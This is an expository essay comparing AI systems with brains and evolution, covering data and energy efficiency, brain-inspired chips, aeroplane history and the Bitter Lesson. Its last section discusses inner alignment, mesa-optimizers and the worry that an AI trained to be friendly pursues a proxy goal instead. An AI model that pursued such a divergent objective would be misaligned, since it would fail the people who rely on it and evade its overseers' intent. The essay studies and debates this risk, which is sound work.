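*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It says that children need three to four orders of magnitude less, but its figures, 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for children, differ by a factor of 150,000, or more than five orders of magnitude. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Brains over Bots*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person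 learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 4.6 million words a year, that is about 420 billion words, close to the total for GPT-3 and far below those for later models.

These ratios compare learners with different skills. A large model can discuss contract law in Portuguese and correct a chemistry problem, which a 13-year-old can't. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats all such comparisons as rough illustrations, because web pages are unlike speech to a child, and children also see, touch and reply. A fairer comparison is to train a machine on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

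### Language models with a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The organisers' own collection includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

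For the 2025 competition, the organisers also limited entrants to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. In 2024, entrants had raised their scores by repeating it many more times, which favoured teams with more computing power and is unlike how children learn language. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 32 models entered. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3, so training on ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's score by 5.7 points.

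The most popular idea was to give the model easy material first, but changing the network's design or its training goal worked better. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they fell well short of people on tests of reading and inference. The organisers also found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. In other research, the circuits for this formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank points out that even a child who hears unusually little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The small models therefore lack an ability that is central to human sample efficiency.

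*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the track's leaderboard by 6 May were 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese. It also reports 85.97 per cent for a model trained on French. Tests in different languages aren't equally hard, so the higher French score doesn't show that the model learned more efficiently.

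Language models seem to learn grammar from family speech more easily than everyday knowledge. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what young children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said. GPT-2 models trained on one family's speech averaged 55 per cent on a simple grammar test, while those trained on all 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens, averaged 67 per cent. On a test of everyday knowledge about people and objects, both scored 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. People rarely say aloud what everyone in the room can see, so transcripts probably leave out much of what a child learns.

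### Do children get better at learning?

The average number of words a child needs may conceal a change with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this with checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children had repeatedly marked the words their child said. The children were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model,

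odds that a child says a given word = *c* × *t*^κ

Here *t* is the child's age and *c* depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, an hour of listening counts for as much at age two as at age one, and if κ is higher, later hours count for more.

The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If κ is 10.6, a child with a 10 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months has a 43 per cent chance at 24 months, compared with only 12 per cent if κ is 1. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ values for individual words clustered around 1.

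The checklists record only what children say, so part of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth and tongue. Frank acknowledges this and offers two explanations for the rest. The brain matures, so a two-year-old processes each sentence faster than a one-year-old. Children also learn how to learn, for example by using the words they know to guess the meaning of a new one. An engineer needn't copy brain maturation, because a machine can start out fast. Learning to learn would be more valuable to copy, but the checklists can't separate its effect from that of maturation.

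### Sixty-one hours of one childhood

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. These 61 hours, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. The model had no built-in rules about what words can mean.

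Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word such as "crib" and four frames from Sam's recordings to choose from. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When they shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the model's score fell to 26.7 per cent, so it had learned from the pairing of words with images.

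Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in useful ways. Another result in the same paper counts against his claim. The model scored 34.7 per cent on photographs of objects against a white background, which were unlike anything in Sam's home, while CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. CLIP's extra data let it recognise a butterfly in an unfamiliar picture, which toddlers do easily.

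The finding also held for two other children. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including Sam. Models trained on each child's videos learned to match words with objects, and could do so to some extent in the other children's videos.

### Learning a job and learning to move

Adults also learn from little practice. A new employee can watch a colleague handle two awkward invoices and deal with the third herself. A language model can also use examples in its instructions, but its parameters usually stay the same between releases, so it needs notes to remember those examples for the next job. Developers give models lasting skills by training them in advance. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers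 and marking schemes. Some of them only turn old documents into polished Word files. The model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

Brains also learn physical skills from much less data than machines need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, after 16 years, or roughly 90,000 waking hours, of learning how objects move. Even counting those years, the essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so the robot's body is evidently good enough for many jobs. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still can't reliably do complex, open-ended work.

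Driving is a slightly unfair example, since teenagers with 20 hours of practice crash far more often than experienced drivers. The remote-controlled robot is a better example, because the person and the program use the same arms, motors and cameras.

### Twenty watts for twenty years

The energy a brain uses in growing up is easy to work out:

20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 megawatt-hours

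That is about a third of the electricity an average American home uses in a year. Google researchers estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta reported 30.84 million hours of computing on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, the chips would use about 21,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling.

| | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Equivalent in 20-year childhoods |
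|---|---|---|
| One brain to age 20 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 | about 370 |
| Training the largest Llama 3 (2024) | about 21,600 | about 6,200 |

The Llama training run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years, or one-sixtieth as many. It also performs about 100 times as many operations per joule as Meta's chips did. Together these two factors account for the difference in energy use. But Carlsmith considers estimates as low as 10¹³ FLOP/s plausible, and at that speed a brain performs no more operations per joule than the chips did. Its whole energy advantage would then come from needing fewer operations, so copying its hardware would not make chips more efficient.

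The comparison is uneven because millions of people can share one model, while each person's brain has to learn separately. If 10 million people use the Llama model, its training used about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per person, as much as a brain uses in four and a half days. Copying a trained model takes almost no energy, but every new engineer's brain needs energy to grow and learn. A brain also needs a body, which uses four or five times as much energy as the brain.

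Machines can already use less energy than people for a single answer. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model took 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to write a similar reply, their brain uses 14 times as much. Long jobs, in which a model works for hours and checks its own results, can use far more energy. The clearest advantage of brains is therefore in learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

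### Chips modelled on brains

In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) look to the brain for ways to reduce the electricity and water that AI facilities use. Engineers have tried two of the brain's features in chips. The first is that a synapse stores its strength in the same place that uses it. An ordinary chip stores most of a network's weights in separate memory, and fetching a number from there can take over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. The second is that neurons send signals only occasionally, and a circuit that is idle between signals saves power.

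IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 copied both features. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 190 kilowatts, as much as nearly 10,000 brains use, although Intel says its neurons can run 20 times as fast as real ones.

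IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip kept memory beside the processing circuits but did not imitate the occasional pulses of neurons. It classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process, so much of the energy saving, at least for that task, evidently doesn't depend on pulses. Nobody has trained a leading language model on brain-inspired chips. These chips have done best at running already trained networks small enough to fit in their built-in memory, whereas training a large model requires storing and repeatedly updating billions of numbers.

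### Did evolution do the pre-training?

Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, think the gap shows that AI lacks some basic principle of learning. Sutton wants machines to learn continually from the results of their own actions, as animals do, instead of imitating text. Sutskever stresses that models generalise much worse than people. Like Zador, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, responds that evolution prepares an animal's brain before birth. In his view, training on internet text is a crude substitute for that preparation, and comparing all of that training with one childhood is misleading.

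The genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters, which can fill terabytes. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay therefore concludes that evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

A small amount of inherited information can save a lot of experience if the learner uses it repeatedly. Suppose a child hears a new word that could have 1,000 meanings, and each hearing rules out half of those that remain. The child needs about ten hearings. If an inborn tendency to think of whole objects first leaves only ten candidates, three or four hearings are enough. Over 10,000 words, that tendency saves more than 60,000 hearings. So the genome is too small to hold encyclopaedic knowledge, but its size doesn't rule out inborn tendencies that greatly reduce the experience a child needs.

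Recent inventions such as writing are a better test of Karpathy's view. *Reading Without a Reader* contrasts writing with speech, which children acquire without lessons. Adults who never learned to read fail at tasks such as removing the first sound from a word, but people who learned late in life can do them. Evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for spelling, driving or programming, as Sutskever also argues, yet people learn all three with little practice. After training a model on internet text, AI companies still need hundreds of experts to teach it each skill. If that text stood in for evolution, the model should then learn a new programming language about as easily as an educated adult.

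Inborn preparation is therefore a good explanation for walking and seeing but a poor one for writing software, unless evolution provided a general method of learning. In that case, Karpathy's and Sutton's explanations largely agree, because that method would be the missing principle.

Some people explain the gap by what children see and touch. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person's senses take in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. One participant in the forum discussion *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* thinks that more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data is visual. But people born blind develop the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of that data can't be essential. A learner may still need a body, since blind children handle objects, move around and talk to people about what they are doing.

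### Can more computation replace data?

Some researchers expect machines to make up for scarce data with more computation. The simplest way is to train a larger model, since larger models learn more from each token. A formula from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla suggests how much this can help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments, with α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When developers divide a fixed budget in the best way between N and D, the term for parameters is β/α, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as big for the same total error. That allows it to use less data by a factor of

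1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives a factor of about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. But the formula assumes that the model reads each token only once and that nothing else about its training changes.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments without those restrictions, using only 200 million tokens, which is about as many words as a person takes in by adulthood, by the podcast essay's estimate. The researchers trained larger models on repeated passes through the text, adjusted the training to discourage memorising, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this recipe would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline if computation were unlimited. A single model an eighth the size of the combined models could learn from them and keep 83 per cent of the benefit of combining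 them. In further training on mathematics, the saving in data was 17.5-fold.

These are useful gains, but the gap between Llama 3 and a teenager is 150,000-fold. Results from BabyLM are also mixed. *Findings of the Second* (2024), the report on that year's competition, found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. After the organisers limited repeated passes over the training data in 2025, this relationship almost disappeared in the text-only tracks.

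The brain may make up for having less data by using more computation. A child who hears 12,600 words in 12 hours hears one about every 3.4 seconds, and in that time a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token. The brain would therefore use about 1,400 times as much computation on each word. Much of that is for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, but some may be for working out what a sentence implies or replaying the day's events during sleep.

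Computation replaces human examples best where a program can check thousands of attempts, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to check automatically whether an apology was tactful, or to train a robot to handle plates through ten thousand physical attempts.

Researchers in 2026 are following several of these leads. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) studies networks that pass information through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters, and compares them with BabyLM models. Feng and colleagues study what makes some families' speech better training material than others'. They find that the amount of speech matters, but so do the variety of its words and the way parents and children take turns. Flapping Airplanes is pursuing new methods of learning. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn, one of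 its investors, calls data-efficient models the bottleneck to the next level of AI.

AI companies can earn a great deal without removing that bottleneck. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that it would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one, but a company can spread the cost of training a model this way over billions of sessions. This works for tasks that many customers share, but not for the habits of one family firm, whose bookkeeper learned them in her first week from a few examples that nobody wrote down.

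## When does copying nature help, and when does it mislead?

Brains learn from little data and run on little power, but an engineer who wants the same advantages has to decide which features of the brain to copy. The inventors of the aeroplane had to make the same choice about birds, and writers on AI have cited the invention of the aeroplane in their arguments since at least the 1970s. The inventors' letters and books show that birds both helped and misled them.

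### What birds gave the inventors of the aeroplane

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied flight for more than 20 years before he published a book about it in 1889. In the English edition, *Bird flight as a basis of aviation* (Lilienthal, 1911), he recommends gulls and storks as models for a flying machine.

Lilienthal's most useful finding was that a wing slightly arched from front to back, like a bird's, produces more lift and less drag than a flat one. He fixed flat and arched surfaces of equal area to a rotating arm, moved them through still air at the same angle and measured the force on each. His design rules therefore call for an arch about one twelfth as high as the wing is wide, as in birds. They also call for ten square metres of wing to carry 90 kilograms, roughly the proportion in large birds.

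Copying birds misled Otto Lilienthal about propulsion. He had noticed that the inner part of a gull's wing hardly moves and holds the bird up, while the tips beat and drive it forward. An aeroplane also does these two jobs with separate parts, but Lilienthal wanted the wing to do both. The pilot would beat the wing tips by pushing with one leg at a time. Lilienthal thought it useless to look for other means of doing what nature did so perfectly. According to the Otto Lilienthal Museum, some of his designs had flapping wings, and he made over 2,000 gliding flights between 1891 and 1896, before he died after a fall in one of his gliders.

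Wilbur and Orville Wright gave their 1901 glider the arched wing that Lilienthal had taken from birds, with twice his wing area. It lifted far less than the published tables predicted. In *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, Wright and Wright (1908) recall that they then discarded all the existing data and took their own measurements of nearly fifty small surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They kept the arch but worked out its best shape themselves.

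The Wright brothers used propellers, which they treated as wings that travel in a spiral. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. No bird has a propeller, probably because blood vessels and nerves can't run into a part that spins freely.

### Did the Wrights learn to balance from birds?

The Wright brothers left conflicting statements about how much they owed to birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900), a letter written to a fellow experimenter in May 1900, Wilbur described how buzzards recover when a gust tips them over. He believed they twist their wing tips in opposite directions, and he planned to use the same principle in his glider. Years later, Orville said he could think of nothing original they had learned from watching birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989)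 quotes him comparing it to learning magic from a magician, where you notice the trick only once you know what to look for.

From 1909 the Wrights sued competitors over their patented control system. One competitor, Glenn Curtiss, argued that others had discovered its principle first, so Orville had a reason to play down outside help. Wilbur's letter is better evidence that birds played some part, because he wrote it nine years before the first lawsuit. But he had already tested twisting wings on a kite when he wrote it, and we can't tell from the letter whether he got the idea from the buzzards or recognised it in them afterwards.

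Lilienthal's book fits Orville's comparison. Lilienthal had seen that birds' wings twist, especially near the tips, but he thought the twisting helped propel them. He balanced his own gliders by shifting his weight.

Twisting the wings also made the glider turn the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more air resistance, slowed down and dropped. The Wrights solved this with a movable vertical rudder, which birds don't have. Later designers replaced wing twisting with small hinged surfaces on the wings, which have the same effect.

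The Wrights used birds for comparison as well as for ideas. In his notebook, *Observations on Soaring* (Wright, 1900), Wilbur recorded that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, have more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. Many designers had relied on the V for stability, but the Wrights rejected it. In January 1905 Wilbur told Chanute that he saw no hope of making their machine much more efficient, but would change his mind if shown proof that birds did far better.

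The history of flight can't settle whether AI in the 1970s lacked computing power or ideas, because Moravec and the Wrights drew nearly opposite conclusions from it. Moravec used it to argue that AI needed faster computers, writing that with enough power, even a shingle will fly. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers, Wright (1901) said that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Wright added that someone who merely watches a bird notices the flapping and misses the balancing, because the bird balances so well.

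### McCarthy's objection

Every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but that doesn't show that flapping is the best way for an aircraft to fly. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy accused Moravec of a similar mistake. He called it fallacious to argue for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Turing's remark about cars with legs rests on the same idea.

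McCarthy allowed that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who might only have been comparing nerves with hormones. The 1978 version of Moravec's essay supports this milder reading, because its comparison of the two is about evolution and gives engineers no advice. Moravec wrote that neurons can carry a greater variety of signals in a given space than hormones can, and that this advantage seems to have been overwhelming, since all animals of more than a few cells have neural nets. (Sponges are an exception.)

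Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all leading AI, so the conclusion McCarthy attributed to Moravec was right, but the reasoning McCarthy attacked is still poor. Animals probably inherited their neurons from one or two ancestors, so the millions of species that have them count as only one or two independent cases. Neurons also outcompeted hormones, which doesn't show that they would outperform computer programs. Someone who used the same reasoning to design vehicles would have chosen flapping wings and legs.

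A better argument was available in 1976. Brains showed that networks of neurons can see and talk, while nobody had a hand-written program that could do either nearly as well. This was a good reason to keep working on networks, and McCarthy's objection doesn't affect it, because the argument doesn't assume that networks are the best design. But engineers couldn't use it to work out what kind of network to build. The kind that succeeded depends on backpropagation, which brains may be unable to carry out in its usual form, so McCarthy was right that engineers can use designs that evolution can't.

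### Three reasons to depart from an evolved design

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a more systematic way to judge when people can improve on evolution. They were writing about enhancing human beings, for example with drugs that improve memory. They recommend asking why people haven't already evolved the proposed improvement. If nobody can think of a reason, it probably has a hidden drawback.

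One reason copying nature can mislead is that conditions have changed. Our ancestors were often short of food, so a trait that burned more energy could be harmful then and harmless now.

Copying nature can also mislead because natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people may want something else. Bostrom and Sandberg give the analogy of a mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW but could convert one to collect rainwater.

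Evolution may have been unable to reach a better design. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so selection can't easily shrink it away. Evolution may also have had too little time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

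An AI designer can ask why the brain has a certain feature and whether the reason applies to a machine. A doctor who doesn't know why a healthy body has some feature can leave it alone, but a designer who doesn't know why the brain has one must still decide whether to copy it.

Neurons send signals over long distances as spikes, brief pulses of nearly constant size. Nerve fibres leak, so signals would fade within millimetres if each stretch of fibre didn't renew the spike as it passed. Metal wires would have been better. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that some bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but living things have no way to join them into continuous metal. In the retina, where many signals travel less than a millimetre, most neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes. Spikes therefore seem to be mainly a way to make up for poor wiring, which computer chips don't need. They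 also save power, which may be worth imitating by other means.

**Local learning rules.** A synapse seems to change in response to signals that reach it, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects and the dopamine around it. Backpropagation also needs exact information from elsewhere in the network, which a computer can look up but cells have no known way to deliver, so local rules may be a limitation that engineers have escaped. But Bostrom and Sandberg caution that it isn't enough to show that evolution couldn't use a particular method, because it might have achieved the same effect in another way. Brains may have their own way of finding out which synapses to change, and it may be better than backpropagation, since people need so much less data than machines do. Designers can therefore use more than local signals and still learn a lot from how brains manage with them.

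**Sleep.** Bostrom and Sandberg warn that sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy and keeping animals out of danger at night. If it had only those two, a machine would have no use for it. Dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time, which lets them keep surfacing to breathe. Evolution changed how they sleep but didn't get rid of it, so sleep probably does something that brains can't easily do while awake. One candidate is replaying memories. A machine might need to do that job too, but it wouldn't have to stop working, because one copy could train while another dealt with customers.

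The brain runs on about 20 watts. It takes 60 per cent of a newborn's energy, so a brain that needed more power could have starved the child, whereas a data centre can buy more electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that needed a thousand times as much power as the brain to do an engineer's job would use $2 of electricity an hour, much less than the engineer's wage. Low power matters more for a robot that has to carry its own battery, or when a company runs millions of copies of a machine. But designers can't copy low power directly. They have to find out which features of the brain produce it, and some of those features may also make the brain slow.

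People can easily make up a plausible evolutionary story for almost any feature, and nobody can re-run evolution to check it. AI designers can at least test the feature itself by building versions of a system with and without it. The three questions are most useful for deciding which tests to run first.

Machines will probably overtake people most easily at tasks that natural selection did little to prepare the brain for. Bostrom and Sandberg give mathematical ability as an example of something that people may value beyond its contribution to evolutionary fitness. Proving theorems did little for our ancestors' survival, so there is little reason to expect the brain to be particularly well designed for it. Walking over rough ground and recognising faces were important for far longer, so the brain's methods for these tasks deserve more attention.

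### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a different warning from 70 years of AI research. Researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but the programs then stop improving much, and general methods that can use more computation overtake them.

The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers eventually abandoned most of the features they had designed by hand. Sutton concludes that search and learning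 are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added.

Sutton criticises people's ideas about how they think, not facts about the brain, but his argument also applies to structure copied from brains. Copying a structure fixes part of the solution in advance. That helps when data and computation are scarce, but it can get in the way when training could find something better. In 2019 Sutton listed convolution among the few things still built into vision networks. A year later, the Vision Transformer did slightly better than convolutional networks when trained on enough photographs.

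Copying how brains learn is different, because a better learning method makes additional computation more useful. Sutton wants to build in methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered. If the genome contains mostly rules for growth and learning, brains are built this way, and an engineer who copied those rules would be following Sutton's advice.

The distinction between structure and learning isn't sharp, though. The transformer is a structure people designed, and it succeeded largely because it lets chips do more calculations at once. A structure borrowed from the brain could have the same advantage. A borrowed feature looks promising if its benefit grows as the network gets larger, and unpromising if the benefit shrinks.

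Sutton's examples also come from areas where computers could get plenty of practice or data. Where data is the main limit, as it is for robots, built-in structure is likely to stay useful for longer.

### Do machines usually fall short of nature?

AI forecasters have also compared machines with organisms to estimate how much computation an AI will need. If the things people build typically need ten times as much energy as their natural counterparts, perhaps an AI will need ten times as much computation as a brain. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra's lifetime anchor looked too low for this reason.

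AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) tested this idea on two animals and, after an update in 2022, ten machines. It used two measures. One is how far a flyer travels on a given amount of energy, and the other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass. These are some of the average estimates:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
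|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

AI Impacts first compared the energy efficiency of flying animals and machines without including the Zephyr. The albatross beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight on the measure that included mass, and the butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine on the same energy. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing these results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won." Adding the Zephyr put the best machine 50 times ahead of the best animal on the measure that included mass, and cut the butterfly's lead in distance to a factor of about 200.

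The Zephyr's score of 111.7 isn't a credible measure of efficiency because the calculation leaves out the energy the aircraft collects from the sun. If the score were accurate, the aircraft would have to glide more than 1,000 metres for every metre it sank, and the best gliders manage about 70.

The albatross's score benefits from a similar omission, because it doesn't count the energy the bird takes from the wind. An albatross can glide roughly 20 metres for each metre it sinks, and muscles turn about a quarter of the energy in food into work. Without help from the wind, it would therefore score about 0.5, slightly less than the Boeing.

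Distance travelled per unit of energy depends mostly on size. The butterfly travels about 170 million times as far as the Boeing on the same energy, but the Boeing weighs nearly 500 million times as much.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence because it compared so few flyers, and none of them evolved or was built purely to save energy. Experts also disagree about how efficient animals are. Jim Usherwood, an animal flight researcher at the Royal Veterinary College in London, argues in Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight* that attempts to copy birds and insects are largely doomed because these animals are so inefficient. His view is compatible with the albatross's high score because albatrosses save energy by soaring and rarely flap.

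The gap between machines and nature varies too much from one field to another to give us a standard correction for comparing AI with natural intelligence. A typical solar panel turns about 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store only about 1 per cent as chemical energy. But plants are far ahead by other measures, since they grow from seeds and repair some of their own damage.

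## Do human motives offer a model for an AI's motives?

A machine that can do most human work will probably pursue goals of some kind, so an AI designer has to care about motives, whereas an aircraft designer can copy a bird's wing without caring what the bird wants. Writers on AI safety have drawn opposite lessons from the goals that people ended up with.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes, yet hardly anyone wants copies of her genes for their own sake. People want sex, love, status and families. These wants used to lead to children fairly reliably, but contraception now lets people satisfy some of them without having any. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that birth rates have fallen in every region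 of the world since 1950. They also imagine a safe treatment that protects a child from all disease by replacing her DNA with something else, and they expect that many parents would be thrilled, although the child would no longer carry their genes. They fear that an AI trained to be friendly will likewise pursue something that merely coincided with friendliness during training.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied terms for this problem. A training procedure is a "base optimizer" because it searches for parameters that score well. The network it produces may perform a task without searching, as an image classifier does. But if the network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, it is a "mesa-optimizer", and getting its objective to match the intended one is the problem of inner alignment.

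Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also work on AI safety, find human motives encouraging. People often care about strangers, and even about animals that can do nothing for them in return, so a general intelligence can have such motives. Something in each person's brain produces them, and engineers might learn from it even if human kindness is too unreliable to trust with great power. Cargo planes likewise fly by the same aerodynamic principles as birds, though no bird can lift a ton.

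Both lessons are existence proofs, and they are compatible. Contraception shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, and kindness shows that a mind can want good things for others. Neither is evidence of how likely either result is in a machine. The nearest human parallel to a powerful AI's treatment of people may be our treatment of animals, which is inconsistent, since many people who would spend a lot of money to save a sick dog also eat pork.

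Jacob Cannell disputes the warning in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that human intelligence has been a huge success in evolutionary terms, since there are so many of us. He adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should expect to find ruins left by some that died out. But probably no earlier species on Earth was intelligent enough to leave ruins, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence. Our own survival is subject to an observation selection effect, because a species that had died out this way would not be around to discuss it.

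### Evolution or upbringing?

Both sides have to decide which part of human history corresponds to training an AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm reads the screen and chooses moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In the evolution of the brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's own algorithm was the inner one. But a brain also learns, which adds a level. Selection shaped the genes, the genes built a brain that could learn, and experience then shaped what that brain came to want.

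Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares it to learning within a lifetime. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in what AI systems can do.) He supposes that a brain makes two adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step, slightly changing how common each gene is. Selection therefore had almost no control over what a particular brain learned. It could set only the brain's design and inborn rewards, and none of those rewards refers to genes. AI developers, by contrast, mostly use gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. Pope concludes that the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness came from an arrangement that no sane developer would copy.

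Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained mind going wrong in new surroundings, because the brains of the people who use it have been learning in the modern world since birth. It would be such a case if those people had grown up on the savannah and then moved to a city. He calls ancestral and modern humans separate "training runs", with much the same design but different data.

Pope adds that anyone who understands why human history went as it did should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show what the comparison with evolution is good for.

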